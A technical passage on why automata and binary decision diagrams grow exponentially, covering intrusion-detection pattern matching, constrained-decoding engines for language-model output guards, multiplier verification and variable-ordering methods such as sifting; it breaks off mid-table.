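Engineers often write rules about sequences of events in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "next", "until" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. An example is "whenever the text gives a dose, a warning eventually follows". *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert, 2022) gives the worst-case growth in size when an LTL formula is translated into an automaton. The growth is doubly exponential for deterministic automata, exponential for nondeterministic ones, and linear for alternating ones, which can also require several paths to succeed together.

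The exponentials come from requirements on later text. A nondeterministic machine has to track the set of formula parts that the rest of the text must still satisfy, and a formula with n parts has up to 2^n such sets. A deterministic machine can't guess which set will turn out to be right, so it has to track a set of these sets.

Suppose a text lists some n-bit codes, followed by a marker and one final code, and the policy forbids the text if the final code is on the list. An LTL formula of length roughly n^2 can express this by comparing the codes bit by bit. But a DFA needs a separate state at the marker for each possible set of listed codes, because any two different sets lead to different verdicts for some final code. There are 2^n possible codes, so the DFA needs at least 2^(2^n) states. That is about 4.3 billion for 5-bit codes and more than 10^308 for 10-bit codes.

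Rules that refer only to the past, such as the word-pair policy, are easier to monitor. A monitor can keep one bit for each part of the formula and update every bit after each symbol, so a formula with n parts needs at most about 2^n states.

### The experience of network intrusion detection

Network security engineers ran into this growth about twenty years ago. An intrusion detection system matches a stream of bytes against thousands of patterns and has to keep up with the network, much as an output guard has to keep up with a model. In April 2003, none of the rules in Snort, one such system, used regular expressions. By February 2006, 1,131 of its 4,867 rules did, according to Yu and colleagues.

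Many of these patterns allow gaps of any length between strings, as in "membername" followed at any later point by "session" and then "player". If l patterns have x such gaps each, the combined DFA needs about (x+1)^l states. Ten patterns with two gaps each therefore need about 3^10 states, the same number as ten word pairs need.

Combining even two patterns can produce a DFA with almost as many states as the product of their separate state counts. Smith and colleagues combined a pattern that matches "retr" followed later by "passwd" with one that matches a line starting with "cmd" and continuing for 200 characters. The first pattern needs 11 states and the second about 205, which gives about 2,255 possible pairs of states. The combined DFA has 2,194 states.

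Their remedy was to add variables to the machine. One bit records whether "retr" has occurred, and one counter replaces the 200 states that only count characters. The combined machine then has 15 states. The variables never influence which state comes next, only whether the machine reports a match, so the states themselves combine almost as cheaply as phrase lists. Smith and colleagues tested this on six sets of patterns from Snort and Cisco:

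| Pattern set | Patterns | States, plain DFA | States with variables | Bits | Counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snort FTP | 72 | over 3.1 million | 769 | 8 | 46 |
| Snort SMTP | 56 | over 3.1 million | 2,415 | 11 | 31 |
| Snort HTTP | 863 | over 3.1 million | 15,266 | 172 | 15 |
| Cisco FTP | 38 | over 3.1 million | 527 | 11 | 12 |
| Cisco SMTP | 102 | over 3.1 million | 3,879 | 8 | 3 |
| Cisco HTTP | 551 | over 3.1 million | 11,982 | 13 | 10 |

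The figures for plain DFAs are lower bounds, and the true sizes may be much larger. For the Cisco FTP set, the computer ran out of memory after combining 23 of the 38 patterns.

The variables add work at each character. At first, the Snort FTP machine executed about 39 instructions per state on average. Smith and colleagues reduced this to less than one, mainly by calculating in advance when each counter would run out instead of decreasing it at every byte. The optimized machines ran almost as fast as plain DFAs and needed at most 36 bytes of memory per network connection.

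The same method works for the hospital's policy. Twenty names and twenty diagnoses of eight letters each need a phrase machine with at most 321 states, plus 40 bits to record which words have occurred. To determine which tokens a model may write next, a constrained decoder now has to check the bits as well as the current state, and remove the partner of every word that has already occurred.

### Running machines side by side

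Another remedy is to combine only patterns whose combined DFA stays small. Yu and colleagues tested every pair of patterns for conflict, meaning that the combined DFA was larger than the two separate DFAs put together. They then built groups greedily, adding the patterns with the fewest conflicts until a group reached a size limit. A set of 648 patterns for web traffic had no conflicts and fit into one DFA of 6,218 states.

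Another set, 70 patterns that identify network protocols, had to be split across several machines. It took 10 machines with 4,267 states in total when each was limited to 617 states, and 3 machines with 29,986 states in total when the limit was 16,000. The scanner does one table lookup per machine for each byte, so using the larger machines cuts the lookups per byte from ten to three. On one set of recorded traffic, the three machines processed 691 megabits per second, compared with about 1 for the NFA-based program then in use. They needed 13.6 MB of memory instead of 1.6 MB.

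For the 20 word pairs, four machines with five pairs each need 244 states apiece, or 976 in total, and four lookups per word.

Separate machines enforce bans exactly, because a text is forbidden if any machine rejects it. They are less suitable for constrained decoding when some rules require text instead of banning it. One rule might require the output to end with a certain disclaimer, while another bans a word in that disclaimer. Each machine can still reach an accepting state on its own, but no text satisfies both rules. Finding such dead ends requires analyzing the machines together. Dexter Kozen proved in 1977 that deciding whether there is a text that every DFA in a given list accepts is PSPACE-complete, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

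### Building states only when a text reaches them

A text of n characters can visit at most n + 1 states, however large the full machine is. A lazy DFA therefore begins with only the start state, computes each new state when a text first reaches it, and stores the result for reuse. In the policy with 20 word pairs, a text can visit at most 22 of the 3.5 billion states, because each pair can contribute only one word before the text becomes forbidden.

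A program can compute the states with derivatives, which Janusz Brzozowski introduced in 1964. The derivative of a rule by a character is the rule that applies to the rest of the text after that character. After a message names patient 7, for example, the remaining rule is to block the message if the rest contains patient 7's diagnosis or completes any other pair. Derivatives handle complement and intersection directly. For example, the derivative of "A and B" is the intersection of A's derivative and B's derivative. The program therefore doesn't have to build an exponentially large machine before it reads the first character. But each group of prefixes that the Myhill-Nerode test separates has its own derivative, so building all the derivatives would produce at least as many states as the smallest DFA has.

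Lazy construction makes the time per character less predictable. Yu and colleagues point out that attackers can easily construct network packets that keep sending a lazy DFA into states it hasn't built yet, which slows down the scan. A user who can steer a model's output might be able to slow a guard in the same way. Stored states also accumulate across outputs, so the program must limit their number. Nobody can inspect the whole machine in advance or compare it state by state with another policy's.

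One compromise is to build only part of the machine in advance. *A Hybrid Finite Automaton for Practical Deep Packet Inspection* (Becchi and Crowley, 2007) combines a DFA with NFA parts for the terms that would otherwise cause exponential growth. Earlier methods compressed finished DFAs, which doesn't help when the DFA is too large to build.

### How constrained decoders handle the growth

Programs that constrain language models can likewise do their work before or during generation, and they must also compute which tokens each state allows. Three widely used open engines do this work at different times. Outlines translates a JSON schema into a regular expression and compiles it before generation starts. XGrammar computes most of the token checks in advance and the rest during generation. Guidance, through its engine llguidance, does nearly everything during generation.

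*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) measured how long the engines took to compile schemas from real software. The median time for each collection of schemas was 3.5 to 8 seconds for Outlines, 0.1 to 0.3 seconds for XGrammar, and about 0.01 seconds or less for Guidance. Outlines often took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to compile schemas that limited the length of a list or listed the allowed values.

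Doing the work later can make each step slower. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) reports that, for a list of 10,000 allowed names, llguidance compiled in 24 milliseconds and XGrammar in 239. But llguidance then needed about 141 microseconds per token, and XGrammar about 6. *GRID* (2026) found the opposite order on 315 varied schemas, with averages of 20 microseconds for llguidance and 101 for XGrammar, so the faster engine depends on the schema. The difference hardly matters for a single user, since the model tested by Geng and colleagues took about 15 milliseconds per token.

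Computing everything in advance takes a lot of time and memory for large grammars. The method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) takes half a minute to a minute for a typical JSON schema. For the database language SQL, it takes about 1.3 hours and 250 GiB of memory. This is acceptable for a programming language, whose grammar rarely changes, but impractical for an AI agent whose set of available tools changes with every request.

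For such agents, *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays most of the work for each state until generation reaches it. It also replaces the engine's original parser, because that parser's number of states could grow exponentially for ambiguous grammars. The new parser keeps a list of all partial parses that are still possible, much as a program that runs an NFA keeps a list of active states. While the model is still processing the prompt, the engine prepares the token checks likely to take longest, and it reuses results for parts that different schemas share. Compilation is more than six times as fast as in earlier engines.

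Dang and Ermon avoided the growth by staying with NFAs for SQL. Their 20 machines, one for each database schema, have a median of 8,796 states and a maximum of 19,509. The output always follows the grammar, but their method samples a text more often if the NFA has several paths for it, so the probabilities only approximate the intended ones. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues) stores automata as matrices and updates all active states at once on a GPU. For function calls, this took 10% more time per token than unconstrained generation.

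Other systems set a size limit. The compiler in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) stops with an error at 200,000 states by default. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) left out 20 of 90 test schemas because their automata had more than 230 states or 7.5 million transitions. Results from these tests apply only to the schemas that were small enough to include, and schema sizes vary widely. *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) translated 9,558 real schemas into grammars with a median of 20 rules and a maximum of 28,422.

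### Anthropic's limits

Commercial providers have limits too. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for the feature that makes its Claude models follow a schema, listed these limits per request as of October 2026:

- 24 optional parameters
- 16 parameters with union types, which allow a choice between several types of value
- 20 tools with strictly enforced schemas
- 180 seconds for compilation

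The first three limits apply to the total across all strict schemas in the request. A schema that meets them can still fail, because internal limits also restrict the size of the compiled grammar. According to Anthropic, each optional parameter "roughly doubles a portion of the grammar's state space", and union types make the computation needed for compilation grow exponentially.

Anthropic puts required parameters first, then optional ones, with each group in schema order. A DFA therefore only has to track which parameter came last, which takes far fewer states than doubling with each optional parameter. The doubling would be unavoidable if optional parameters could appear in any order, like the unordered fields in the previous section. Since the order is fixed, the doubling probably comes from the way the system compiles schemas, although the documentation doesn't explain it.

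The system also rejects most rules that involve counting, such as minimum and maximum text lengths, numerical ranges, and lists with at least two items. It supports repetition in regular expressions, but not large ranges. A plain automaton needs one state per count for these rules, and the counts multiply when rules combine.

For schemas that are too complex, Anthropic recommends strict enforcement for only the most important tools, making optional parameters required, flattening nested structures, and splitting tools across several requests. Splitting tools is like grouping rules into separate machines in intrusion detection, except that no single request gives the model access to all the tools.

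## What did hardware verification find about decision diagrams that grow exponentially?

The machines in the previous section grew because they had to track many rules or positions at once. Chip designers found exponential growth in a single function, multiplying two numbers. Their research since the 1980s shows how to prove that a function has no small decision diagram, and how to check such a function without one.

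### Why chip designers adopted decision diagrams

Chip designers need to know that a circuit computes the function in its specification, but most circuits have too many possible inputs to test them all. Bryant (1986), in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*, verified designs for an arithmetic logic unit, the part of a processor that adds and compares numbers. The 64-bit design has 134 input bits, so it has about 2 × 10^40 possible inputs.

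Bryant proved that for a given order of the bits, each function has exactly one reduced decision diagram, and every other diagram in that order is larger. A program can therefore build one reduced diagram from the circuit and another from the specification, and check whether the two match. Comparing formulas is harder because formulas that look different can describe the same function.

*Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (Bryant, 1992) uses three rules to reduce the decision diagram of a three-bit function. We can read the function as a policy that forbids the output if X3 is 1 and at least one of X1 and X2 is 1. The full decision tree has one node that tests X1, two that test X2 and four that test X3, with eight answers at the bottom.

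1. Merge identical answers. The eight answers become one "forbidden" and one "permitted".
2. Merge nodes that test the same bit and have the same destinations. Three of the four X3 nodes lead to "permitted" on 0 and "forbidden" on 1, so they become one node. Five test nodes remain.
3. Delete any node whose two edges lead to the same place. If X1 and X2 are both 0, the output is permitted whatever X3 is, so that X3 node goes. If X1 is 1, the value of X2 doesn't matter, so that X2 node goes too. Three test nodes remain, one for each bit.

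The formulas "(X1 or X2) and X3" and "(X1 and X3) or (X2 and X3)" both lead to this diagram.

Real programs build a diagram by starting from the input bits and combining diagrams gate by gate, which avoids constructing the exponentially large full tree. Combining two diagrams takes time roughly proportional to the product of their sizes, as in the product construction for DFAs. Each step is fast, but the sizes can multiply from step to step. Ponzio (1995) points out in *Restricted Branching Programs and Hardware Verification* that the final diagram can therefore still be exponentially larger than the circuit.

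The decision diagrams for the arithmetic logic units didn't grow exponentially. The largest had 197 nodes for the 4-bit design and 2,897 for the 64-bit design, an increase of 45 nodes for each extra bit. Checking the 64-bit design took about 96 minutes on a computer that ran a million instructions per second.

### Almost every function has a huge diagram

Small diagrams like these can represent only a small fraction of all possible functions. There are 2^(2^n) functions of n bits, because each of the 2^n inputs can have either verdict, and there are far fewer small diagrams than that.

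We can describe a diagram with s test nodes by listing which bit each node tests and where its two edges lead. This takes about log2(n) + 2 log2(s) bits per node. The numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, which saves about log2(s) bits per node. If s is close to 2^n/n, the remaining log2(n) + log2(s) is about n bits, so diagrams with s nodes can represent at most about 2^(sn) functions. There are 2^(2^n) functions of n bits, so s must be about 2^n/n to represent them all. Diagrams with half as many nodes can represent only about the square root of that number of functions, a vanishingly small share.

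For 16 bytes of text, n is 128 and 2^n/n is about 2.7 × 10^36. No function needs more than a small multiple of that number.

This count can't be used to determine the diagram size of any particular policy. Almost all the functions in it are arbitrary lists of verdicts that nobody could write down in a shorter form. At most about 2^8000 policies fit in 1,000 bytes of prose or code, a negligible share of the 2^(2^128) functions, so the count would be the same whether those policies all had small diagrams or all had enormous ones.

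### How to prove that a diagram must be large

To show that a particular function needs a large diagram, we fix the first m bits in the diagram's order and look at the remaining function of the other bits. As in the Myhill-Nerode test, if two of the 2^m ways to fix these bits leave different functions, they must lead to different nodes. The diagram therefore has at least as many nodes as there are different remaining functions. The smallest diagram has exactly one node testing the next bit for each different remaining function that depends on that bit (Bollig, *Integer Multiplication and the Complexity of Binary Decision Diagrams*).

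Bryant explains the lower bound with a processor that reads one bit at a time. If the processor must store b bits about what it has read, the diagram needs about 2^b nodes.

Computing parity, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd, requires one bit of memory. After we fix any number of bits, the remaining function is either the parity of the rest or its opposite. The decision diagram therefore has one node for the first bit and two for each later bit, or 2n − 1 test nodes for n bits. A 1,000-byte output has 8,000 bits, so its diagram has 15,999 test nodes.

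A counting threshold is true when at least k of the n bits are 1. The result is undecided only while the bits read so far include fewer than k ones and at most n − k zeros. This allows k(n − k + 1) combinations, each of which needs its own test node. With 8,000 bits, a threshold of 5 needs 39,980 nodes and a threshold of 4,000 needs about 16 million. The size grows at most with the square of n, and it is the same for every order of the bits because only the number of ones matters.

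The size of a decision diagram for addition depends on the order in which it reads the bits. Suppose the diagram computes the final carry when we add two n-bit numbers, a and b. If it reads the lowest bit of a, then the lowest bit of b, and so on upwards, it only has to track the current carry. It needs 3n − 1 test nodes, or 191 for 64-bit numbers. If it reads all of a before any of b, it has to track all of a, because each value of a produces a carry for a different set of values of b. For 64-bit numbers, that takes at least 2^64 nodes, or about 1.8 × 10^19.

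Bryant's 1992 survey gives a reason many circuits have small diagrams. It considers circuits whose parts are laid out in a line so that signals run in only one direction. If at most w wires cross any cut through the line, some order of the input bits gives a diagram with at most n × 2^w nodes, where n is now the total number of input bits. In an adder, at most three wires cross any cut, so a 64-bit adder with 128 input bits has a diagram of at most 1,024 nodes for its highest sum bit. The bound is useful only if few wires cross, since each additional wire doubles it.

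### Multiplication

The product of two n-bit numbers has 2n bits. The middle bit, the nth from the right, is the hardest to compute, in the sense that if it had small diagrams for every n, so would all the other bits.

Bryant's 1986 proof sets one of the two numbers being multiplied to a power of two, 2^j. Multiplying by 2^j shifts the other number by j places, so each output bit copies a single bit of that number, and j determines which one. If the diagram tests many of that number's bits before j is determined, it needs a separate node for each combination of their values.

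Every order has this problem for at least one output bit. In any order, at least half the bits of one number are read in the first half, and at least half the bits of the other number are read in the second half. This gives at least n²/4 pairs of an early bit and a late bit. Each pair affects one of 2n − 1 output positions, so some position has at least n/8 pairs. The diagram for that output bit must record the values of at least n/8 early bits, so it has at least 2^(n/8) nodes.

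Bryant (1991), in *On the complexity of VLSI implementations and graph representations of Boolean functions*, proved that the middle bit of the product alone needs at least 2^(n/8) nodes in every order, so giving each output bit its own order does not prevent exponential growth. Bollig (2008) summarizes the proof idea in *On the OBDD complexity of the most significant bit of integer multiplication*. If one number contains only two 1s, the product is the sum of two shifted copies of the other number. For any order of the bits, we can place the two 1s so that the diagram has to add two numbers of at least n/8 bits in an order that is bad for addition.

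The bound is only 256 nodes for 64-bit numbers, which would be easy to store. Woelfel (2000), in *New Bounds on the OBDD-Size of Integer Multiplication via Universal Hashing*, raised it to 2^(n/2)/96, and later to about 2^(n/2)/61. Amano and Maruoka approached the question from the other side by finding an order with a comparatively small diagram. Bollig's survey gives their results as follows, with the sizes worked out for two common lengths:

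| Result for the middle bit | Number of nodes | 64-bit numbers | 128-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryant, every order | at least 2^(n/8) | 256 | 65,536 |
| Woelfel, every order | at least about 2^(n/2)/61 | 70 million | 3 × 10^17 |
| Amano and Maruoka, one order | at most 2.8 × 2^(6n/5) | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^46 |

Woelfel's bound rules out a practical diagram for 128-bit numbers, but at 64 bits the bound is only 70 million nodes, which a modern computer can store. Martin Sauerhoff proved that Amano and Maruoka's order, which researchers believe is one of the best, needs more than 1.62 × 10^21 nodes at 64 bits, though a much better order could still exist.

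The highest bit of the product also needs exponentially many nodes. Bollig proved a lower bound of 2^(n/288) in 2008, and the survey improves it to 2^(n/60), both up to a constant factor. These bounds show that the size eventually grows exponentially, but they give almost no information about the size for 64-bit numbers, where 2^(n/60) is about 2. Ponzio proved that the middle bit remains hard to represent even if different paths through the diagram may test the bits in different orders.

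Engineers gave up on these diagrams at sizes far below 64 bits. In 1986, Bryant needed at most 5,000 nodes for numbers of up to 8 bits, but more than 100,000 for some outputs when the numbers were longer than 10 bits. Ponzio put the limit at 12 bits in 1995, and in 1998 researchers built a diagram for a standard 16-bit test circuit. Kumar, Srivastava and Fujita reported a limit of 18 bits in *Formal Analysis of Integer Multipliers by building Binary Decision Diagram* (2022). With Amano and Maruoka's variable order, each extra bit multiplies the size by about 2.3, so ten times as much memory allows fewer than three more bits.

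### The hidden weighted bit

The hidden weighted bit function also has this problem, even though it involves no arithmetic on large numbers. It counts the 1s in its input and returns the bit whose position equals that count. For example, 01100100 has three 1s, so the answer is the third bit, which is 1. If the input has no 1s, the answer is 0.

Bryant proved in 1991 that this function needs exponentially many nodes in every order. After the diagram has read half of the bits, the unread bits can still change the total, so the total may select any of many bits already read. If two inputs have the same number of 1s so far but differ in one of those bits, some setting of the unread bits makes the total select that bit in both inputs, and the two answers differ. The diagram therefore has to record where many of the 1s were as well as how many it has read.

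A program that reads the input twice avoids this exponential growth. It counts the 1s on the first pass and looks up the right bit on the second, storing only two small numbers. The diagrams grow exponentially because they must test each bit only once, in a fixed order.

### How engineers verify multipliers now

One way to keep the diagrams small is to split the circuit into parts. A multiplier first computes partial products, each combining one bit of a with one bit of b, and then adds them up. Kumar and colleagues treated the partial products as inputs and built diagrams mostly for the addition. These diagrams grow with the cube of n, and the method verified multipliers of up to 32 bits. The lower bounds still hold, because they apply to diagrams that test the original bits of a and b.

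A more radical change was to use SAT solvers, which avoid building a representation of the function. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and searches for values of its variables that make it true. To compare two circuits, engineers give both the same inputs and write a formula that is true if any of their outputs differ. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the circuits are equivalent. The formula is only about as long as the two circuits together, so the main difficulty is finding a proof rather than storing a diagram.

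For multiplication, finding the proof was hard too. In *Toward Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic*, Beame and Liew (2019) cite 2016 tests in which no known technique could verify from such formulas that a × b equals b × a for numbers longer than 16 bits. They proved that this identity has proofs whose length grows only polynomially with n, but solvers don't find them, and the best known proofs grow roughly with the sixth power of n.

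For another basic identity, (a × b) × c = a × (b × c), proofs of the kind that SAT solvers produce must take exponentially many steps. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (Liew, 2026) proves this for most standard multiplier circuits. The exponent is roughly the fourth root of n, so the bound grows too slowly to explain why solvers already fail at 16 bits. The paper also reports that on multiplier tests submitted to the 2025 SAT Competition, the modern solver Kissat did no better than the twenty-year-old MiniSat. Major solvers for this kind of arithmetic therefore rearrange products into a standard form before translating anything into bits.

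Algebra works much better than decision diagrams for verifying multipliers. A verification program turns each gate into a polynomial, so "x and y" becomes xy and "not x" becomes 1 − x. It subtracts the product of the two inputs from the number that the output bits represent, then replaces each gate's variable with its polynomial until only input bits remain. If all the terms cancel, the circuit is correct. Beame and Liew report that a program of this kind verified 64-bit multipliers in less than 10 minutes in 2016, and 128-bit multipliers in less than two hours. The method is much weaker than SAT solvers on circuits that don't do arithmetic.

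Current tools combine SAT solving with algebra. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (Kaufmann and Saccomani, 2026) explains that some multipliers compute their final sums with a fast adder that makes the polynomials grow very large. The tool AMulet2 replaces this adder with a simple one, proves with a SAT solver that the circuit still computes the same outputs, and verifies the rest with algebra. TalisMan2 instead guesses simple equations between the signals in the circuit, proves them with a SAT solver, and uses them to keep the polynomials small.

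Each tool produces separate proofs for the algebra and the SAT solving, and checking them separately doesn't guarantee that both are about the circuit in the original file. Kaufmann and Saccomani solved this problem by combining the proofs into a single theorem in the proof checker Lean. With either tool's method, they certified all 192 multipliers in a standard set, each with 64-bit inputs, and Lean checked each theorem in less than seven minutes.

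### Which text policies behave like multiplication

Every bit of both numbers up to position n can affect the middle bit of a product. Parity also depends on every bit, but its diagram stays small because the earlier bits matter only through whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In multiplication, the later bits determine which of the earlier bits matter and how they combine, so the diagram has to record many of the earlier bits.

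Most of the policies with small machines, such as phrase lists and fixed formats, are like parity or addition with a good variable order. The hospital policy from the previous section is different because it needs more memory for each additional patient.

A checksum depends on every character, but the machine only has to store the running remainder. The check on payment card numbers has ten possible remainders. A 32-bit checksum, like those used to detect damaged files, has about 4.3 billion (2^32), and a machine that reads a message and then its checksum needs at least one state for each.

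A machine that reads from left to right needs a lot of memory to compare distant passages. As the first section showed, it needs 2^100 states to enforce a policy that two 100-bit strings must match. But a diagram that reads the strings side by side, one bit from each at a time, needs only 300 test nodes. This policy is therefore more like addition than multiplication, because a good input order keeps its diagram small, at least when the positions of the strings are known in advance.

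References to earlier items can cause the same growth. Suppose an output lists 100 people, marks whether each one has consented to publication, and then names one of them. If the policy forbids naming anyone who hasn't consented, a left-to-right machine has to store all 100 marks, which takes 2^100 states. A diagram that reads the name first only has to look up one mark. The hidden weighted bit function doesn't allow this reordering, because the marks themselves would determine which person to look up.

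Arithmetic statements are the closest match. Suppose a policy forbids wrong products such as "17 × 24 = 418". A machine that reads left to right has to remember the first number exactly, because the text might continue with "× 1 =", and then the only correct product is that same number. For 20-digit numbers, this takes about 10^20 states. For numbers of up to three digits, the whole check takes fewer than a million states, so an exact machine is practical for much everyday arithmetic.

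Even for long numbers, an ordinary program can enforce the policy by multiplying the two numbers and comparing the result. Chip designers needed diagrams because they had to compare two functions on all possible inputs, whereas a guard judges one output at a time. To compare two versions of a policy, engineers can use a SAT solver, as they do for circuits, to search for a text on which the versions disagree. The search may take too long if the policies involve multiplication.

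Allowing a small chance of error can also make the machine much smaller. Bollig's survey notes that exact diagrams for checking a stated product grow exponentially, but randomized diagrams stay polynomial in size. The randomized check uses only remainders after division by a random prime p. A correct product always passes, while a wrong one passes only if p divides the difference between the stated and the true product.

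For 64-bit numbers, suppose the guard picks p at random from the 137 primes between 1,024 and 2,048. The difference has at most 128 bits, so at most 12 of these primes can divide it. A wrong product therefore has at most a 9% chance of passing. The machine needs fewer than 10 million states because it only has to track two remainders at a time. Running three such machines in parallel, each with its own random prime, reduces this chance to less than 0.1%. The primes must stay secret, since anyone who knew them could write a wrong product that passes every time.

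## Can reading the output in a different order make the diagram small?

Multiplication needs an exponentially large diagram in every reading order, but addition needs one only in a bad order. Some policies that are too large for a left-to-right machine are like addition, so a guard that can choose its reading order may enforce them with a few dozen nodes instead of billions.

### Pairs of flags and pairs of fields

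The hospital policy forbids any message that contains both a patient's name and that patient's diagnosis. Suppose word detectors have scanned a message and set two flags for each of m patients. N1 is 1 if patient 1's name occurred, D1 is 1 if patient 1's diagnosis occurred, and so on. The policy forbids the message if both flags are 1 for any patient.

Bryant used this function in 1986 to show how much the order can matter. If the diagram tests each patient's flags together (N1, D1, N2, D2 and so on), it needs only one node per flag. The N1 node leads to D1 if the name occurred, and the D1 node leads to "forbidden" if the diagnosis occurred. Otherwise, each leads to the next patient's first node, N2. Including the two answer nodes, the diagram has 2m + 2 nodes.

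If the diagram tests all the names before any diagnosis, it has 2^(m+1) nodes. It must record exactly which names occurred, because each of the 2^m combinations rules out a different set of diagnoses. For 20 patients, the names-first order takes about 2.1 million nodes, compared with 42 for the paired order. The diagram can stay small even if each name isn't tested right next to its diagnosis. If it takes the patients in groups of five and tests each group's names before its diagnoses, 20 patients need 250 nodes.

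When a policy requires two fields to match, like the two equal strings in the previous section, the diagram's size depends on the order in which it reads their bits. Suppose a bank's model writes a payment instruction and a confirmation for the customer, and the policy allows the output only if both contain the same n-bit account number. A diagram that alternates between the two numbers, reading one bit from each, needs 3n test nodes. Each position takes three: one for the bit in the instruction and two for the bit in the confirmation, one for each value it might have to match. A diagram that reads the whole first number before the second needs a separate branch for every possible account number, which takes 3(2^n − 1) test nodes. For 32-bit numbers, the totals are 96 and 12.9 billion.

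A policy usually has several rules, and a single diagram must use the same order for all of them. For example, a work roster with 20 people and 20 shifts can be stored as one bit for each pair of person and shift. One rule forbids giving a person more than one shift, and another forbids giving a shift to more than one person. A diagram for the first rule alone needs 760 test nodes if it reads the roster person by person, and a diagram for the second rule alone needs 760 if it reads the roster shift by shift.

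A person-by-person diagram for both rules must also record which shifts are taken. After ten people, the taken shifts can be any of 184,756 sets of ten, so the diagram has at least that many nodes. Reading shift by shift is no better. Ponzio notes that some pairs of functions each have a small diagram but need an exponentially large one when combined, even if different paths may test the bits in different orders. A guard can still run two diagrams with different orders, which takes 1,520 test nodes for the roster. However, the standard method for combining diagrams doesn't work when their orders differ, so analyzing the two rules together is harder.

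### How hard it is to find the best order

The hospital's 40 flags have more than 10^47 possible orders. *Finding the Optimal Variable Ordering for Binary Decision Diagrams* (Friedman and Supowit, 1987) shows how to find the best order without trying them all. The method uses the fact that the number of nodes that test a given bit depends on which bits come before it, but not on their order. As the previous section explained, this number depends on the set of remaining functions, and reordering the earlier bits doesn't change that set.

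The algorithm builds the order from its end:

1. Write out the verdict for each of the 2^n inputs.
2. For each bit, count the nodes that would test it if it came last.
3. For each set of two bits, try each one as the earlier of the two. Add the number of nodes that test it to the count already known for the other bit, and keep the cheaper arrangement.
4. Do the same for sets of three bits, then four, until the set contains all n bits. Each time, only the choice of the earliest bit is new, because the best arrangement of the others is already known.

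For a set of four bits, this leaves 4 candidates instead of 24. For n bits, the running time grows as n² × 3^n, compared with n! × 2^n for trying every order. At 12 bits, that is about 76 million steps instead of 2 trillion. This is fast enough for the circuits Friedman and Supowit had in mind, which had about 11 inputs. The hospital's 40 flags would take about 2 × 10^22 steps, and the list of verdicts alone would have a trillion entries.

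There is probably no fast algorithm that can tell, for every diagram, whether a different order would make it small. Bollig and Wegener (1996) proved in *Improving the Variable Ordering of OBDDs Is NP-Complete* that it is NP-complete to decide, given a diagram and a number s, whether some order gives a diagram with at most s nodes. No algorithm can therefore decide this in polynomial time unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

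Sieling's *On the Existence of Polynomial Time Approximation Schemes for OBDD Minimization* gives a simpler reason why the problem is hard if the function is given as a circuit. The smallest diagram for a circuit that always outputs 0 has no test nodes. An algorithm that found the size of the smallest diagram could therefore be used to determine whether any input makes the circuit output 1, which is NP-hard.

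Finding even a fairly good order is hard. *The Nonapproximability of OBDD Minimization* (Sieling, 1998) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an order whose diagram is at most c times as large as the best order's, for any constant c, even 1,000.

These theorems are about the worst case, but engineers usually know something about their function. Bryant reported from experience in 1986 that someone who understands the problem can generally choose a suitable order without great difficulty. Bryant added in the 1992 survey that the order doesn't have to be the best, as long as it avoids exponential growth. For the hospital policy, anyone who knows which flags belong together can write down a good order at once.

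### Sifting

Early programs chose an order before they built the diagram. According to Rudell (1993), in *Dynamic variable ordering for ordered binary decision diagrams*, such orders were often not good enough for the program to finish with limited memory. Rudell's method, called sifting, improves the order of an existing diagram, and a program can use it repeatedly during construction:

1. Choose a bit.
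2. Swap it with its neighbor in the order, over and over, until it has been in every position. Record the size of the diagram each time.
3. Move it back to the position where the diagram was smallest.
4. Repeat with each of the other bits.

The swaps are fast because each one only redirects edges within the two levels of the diagram that test the swapped bits, as Drechsler and Günther explain. Each of the other bits still has the same bits before it, so by Friedman and Supowit's argument the number of nodes that test it can't change.

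For three patients, the order N1, N2, N3, D1, D2, D3 gives 14 test nodes. Suppose sifting starts with D1. Moving D1 one place forward reduces the diagram to 10 test nodes, and moving it one more place, right after N1, reduces it to 8. No other position is better, so D1 stays there. Moving D2 next to N2 then gives 6 test nodes, which is the minimum because the verdict depends on all six flags.

Starting with N1 would have been less successful, because the diagram has 14 test nodes wherever N1 goes if the other flags stay in place. Sifting moves one bit at a time, so it can miss improvements that require moving several. The CUDD library therefore also offers versions that move groups of bits together, as well as simulated annealing and genetic algorithms, all based on the same swap. Pištek (2023) implemented sifting with parallel swaps for multi-core computers in *Dynamic variable reordering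 for Binary Decision Diagrams*.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) applied reordering to a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system looks up whether to turn, and how sharply, in five tables of about 90 million entries each. Six quantities, such as distance, angle and speed, determine the entry and together take 30 bits. For one table, reading the quantities one after another gave a diagram of 902,180 nodes, and CUDD's reordering reduced it to 483,638. The new order mixes bits from different quantities and mostly tests their leading bits first.

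When Boniol and colleagues restarted the reordering from this result, the order barely changed. They take this as a sign that it is close to optimal, but it may only mean that the method's small changes no longer help. The saving is modest compared with that for the account numbers, probably because each quantity has at most six bits, so a bad order can't enlarge the diagram as much.

The diagrams reproduce the tables' advice exactly, unlike the neural networks that other researchers have trained to replace the tables. Boniol and colleagues tested five of these networks, which matched the tables in 92% to 99% of the situations that require no action, but in only 57% to 70% of those that require a turn.

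More expensive searches than sifting don't always give better orders. Miao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *BDD2Seq*, compared sifting with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best orders found so far, on three standard circuits:

| Circuit | Input bits | Nodes, sifting | Time | Nodes, genetic algorithm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c880 | 60 | 11,437 | 0.7 s | 6,127 | 208 s |
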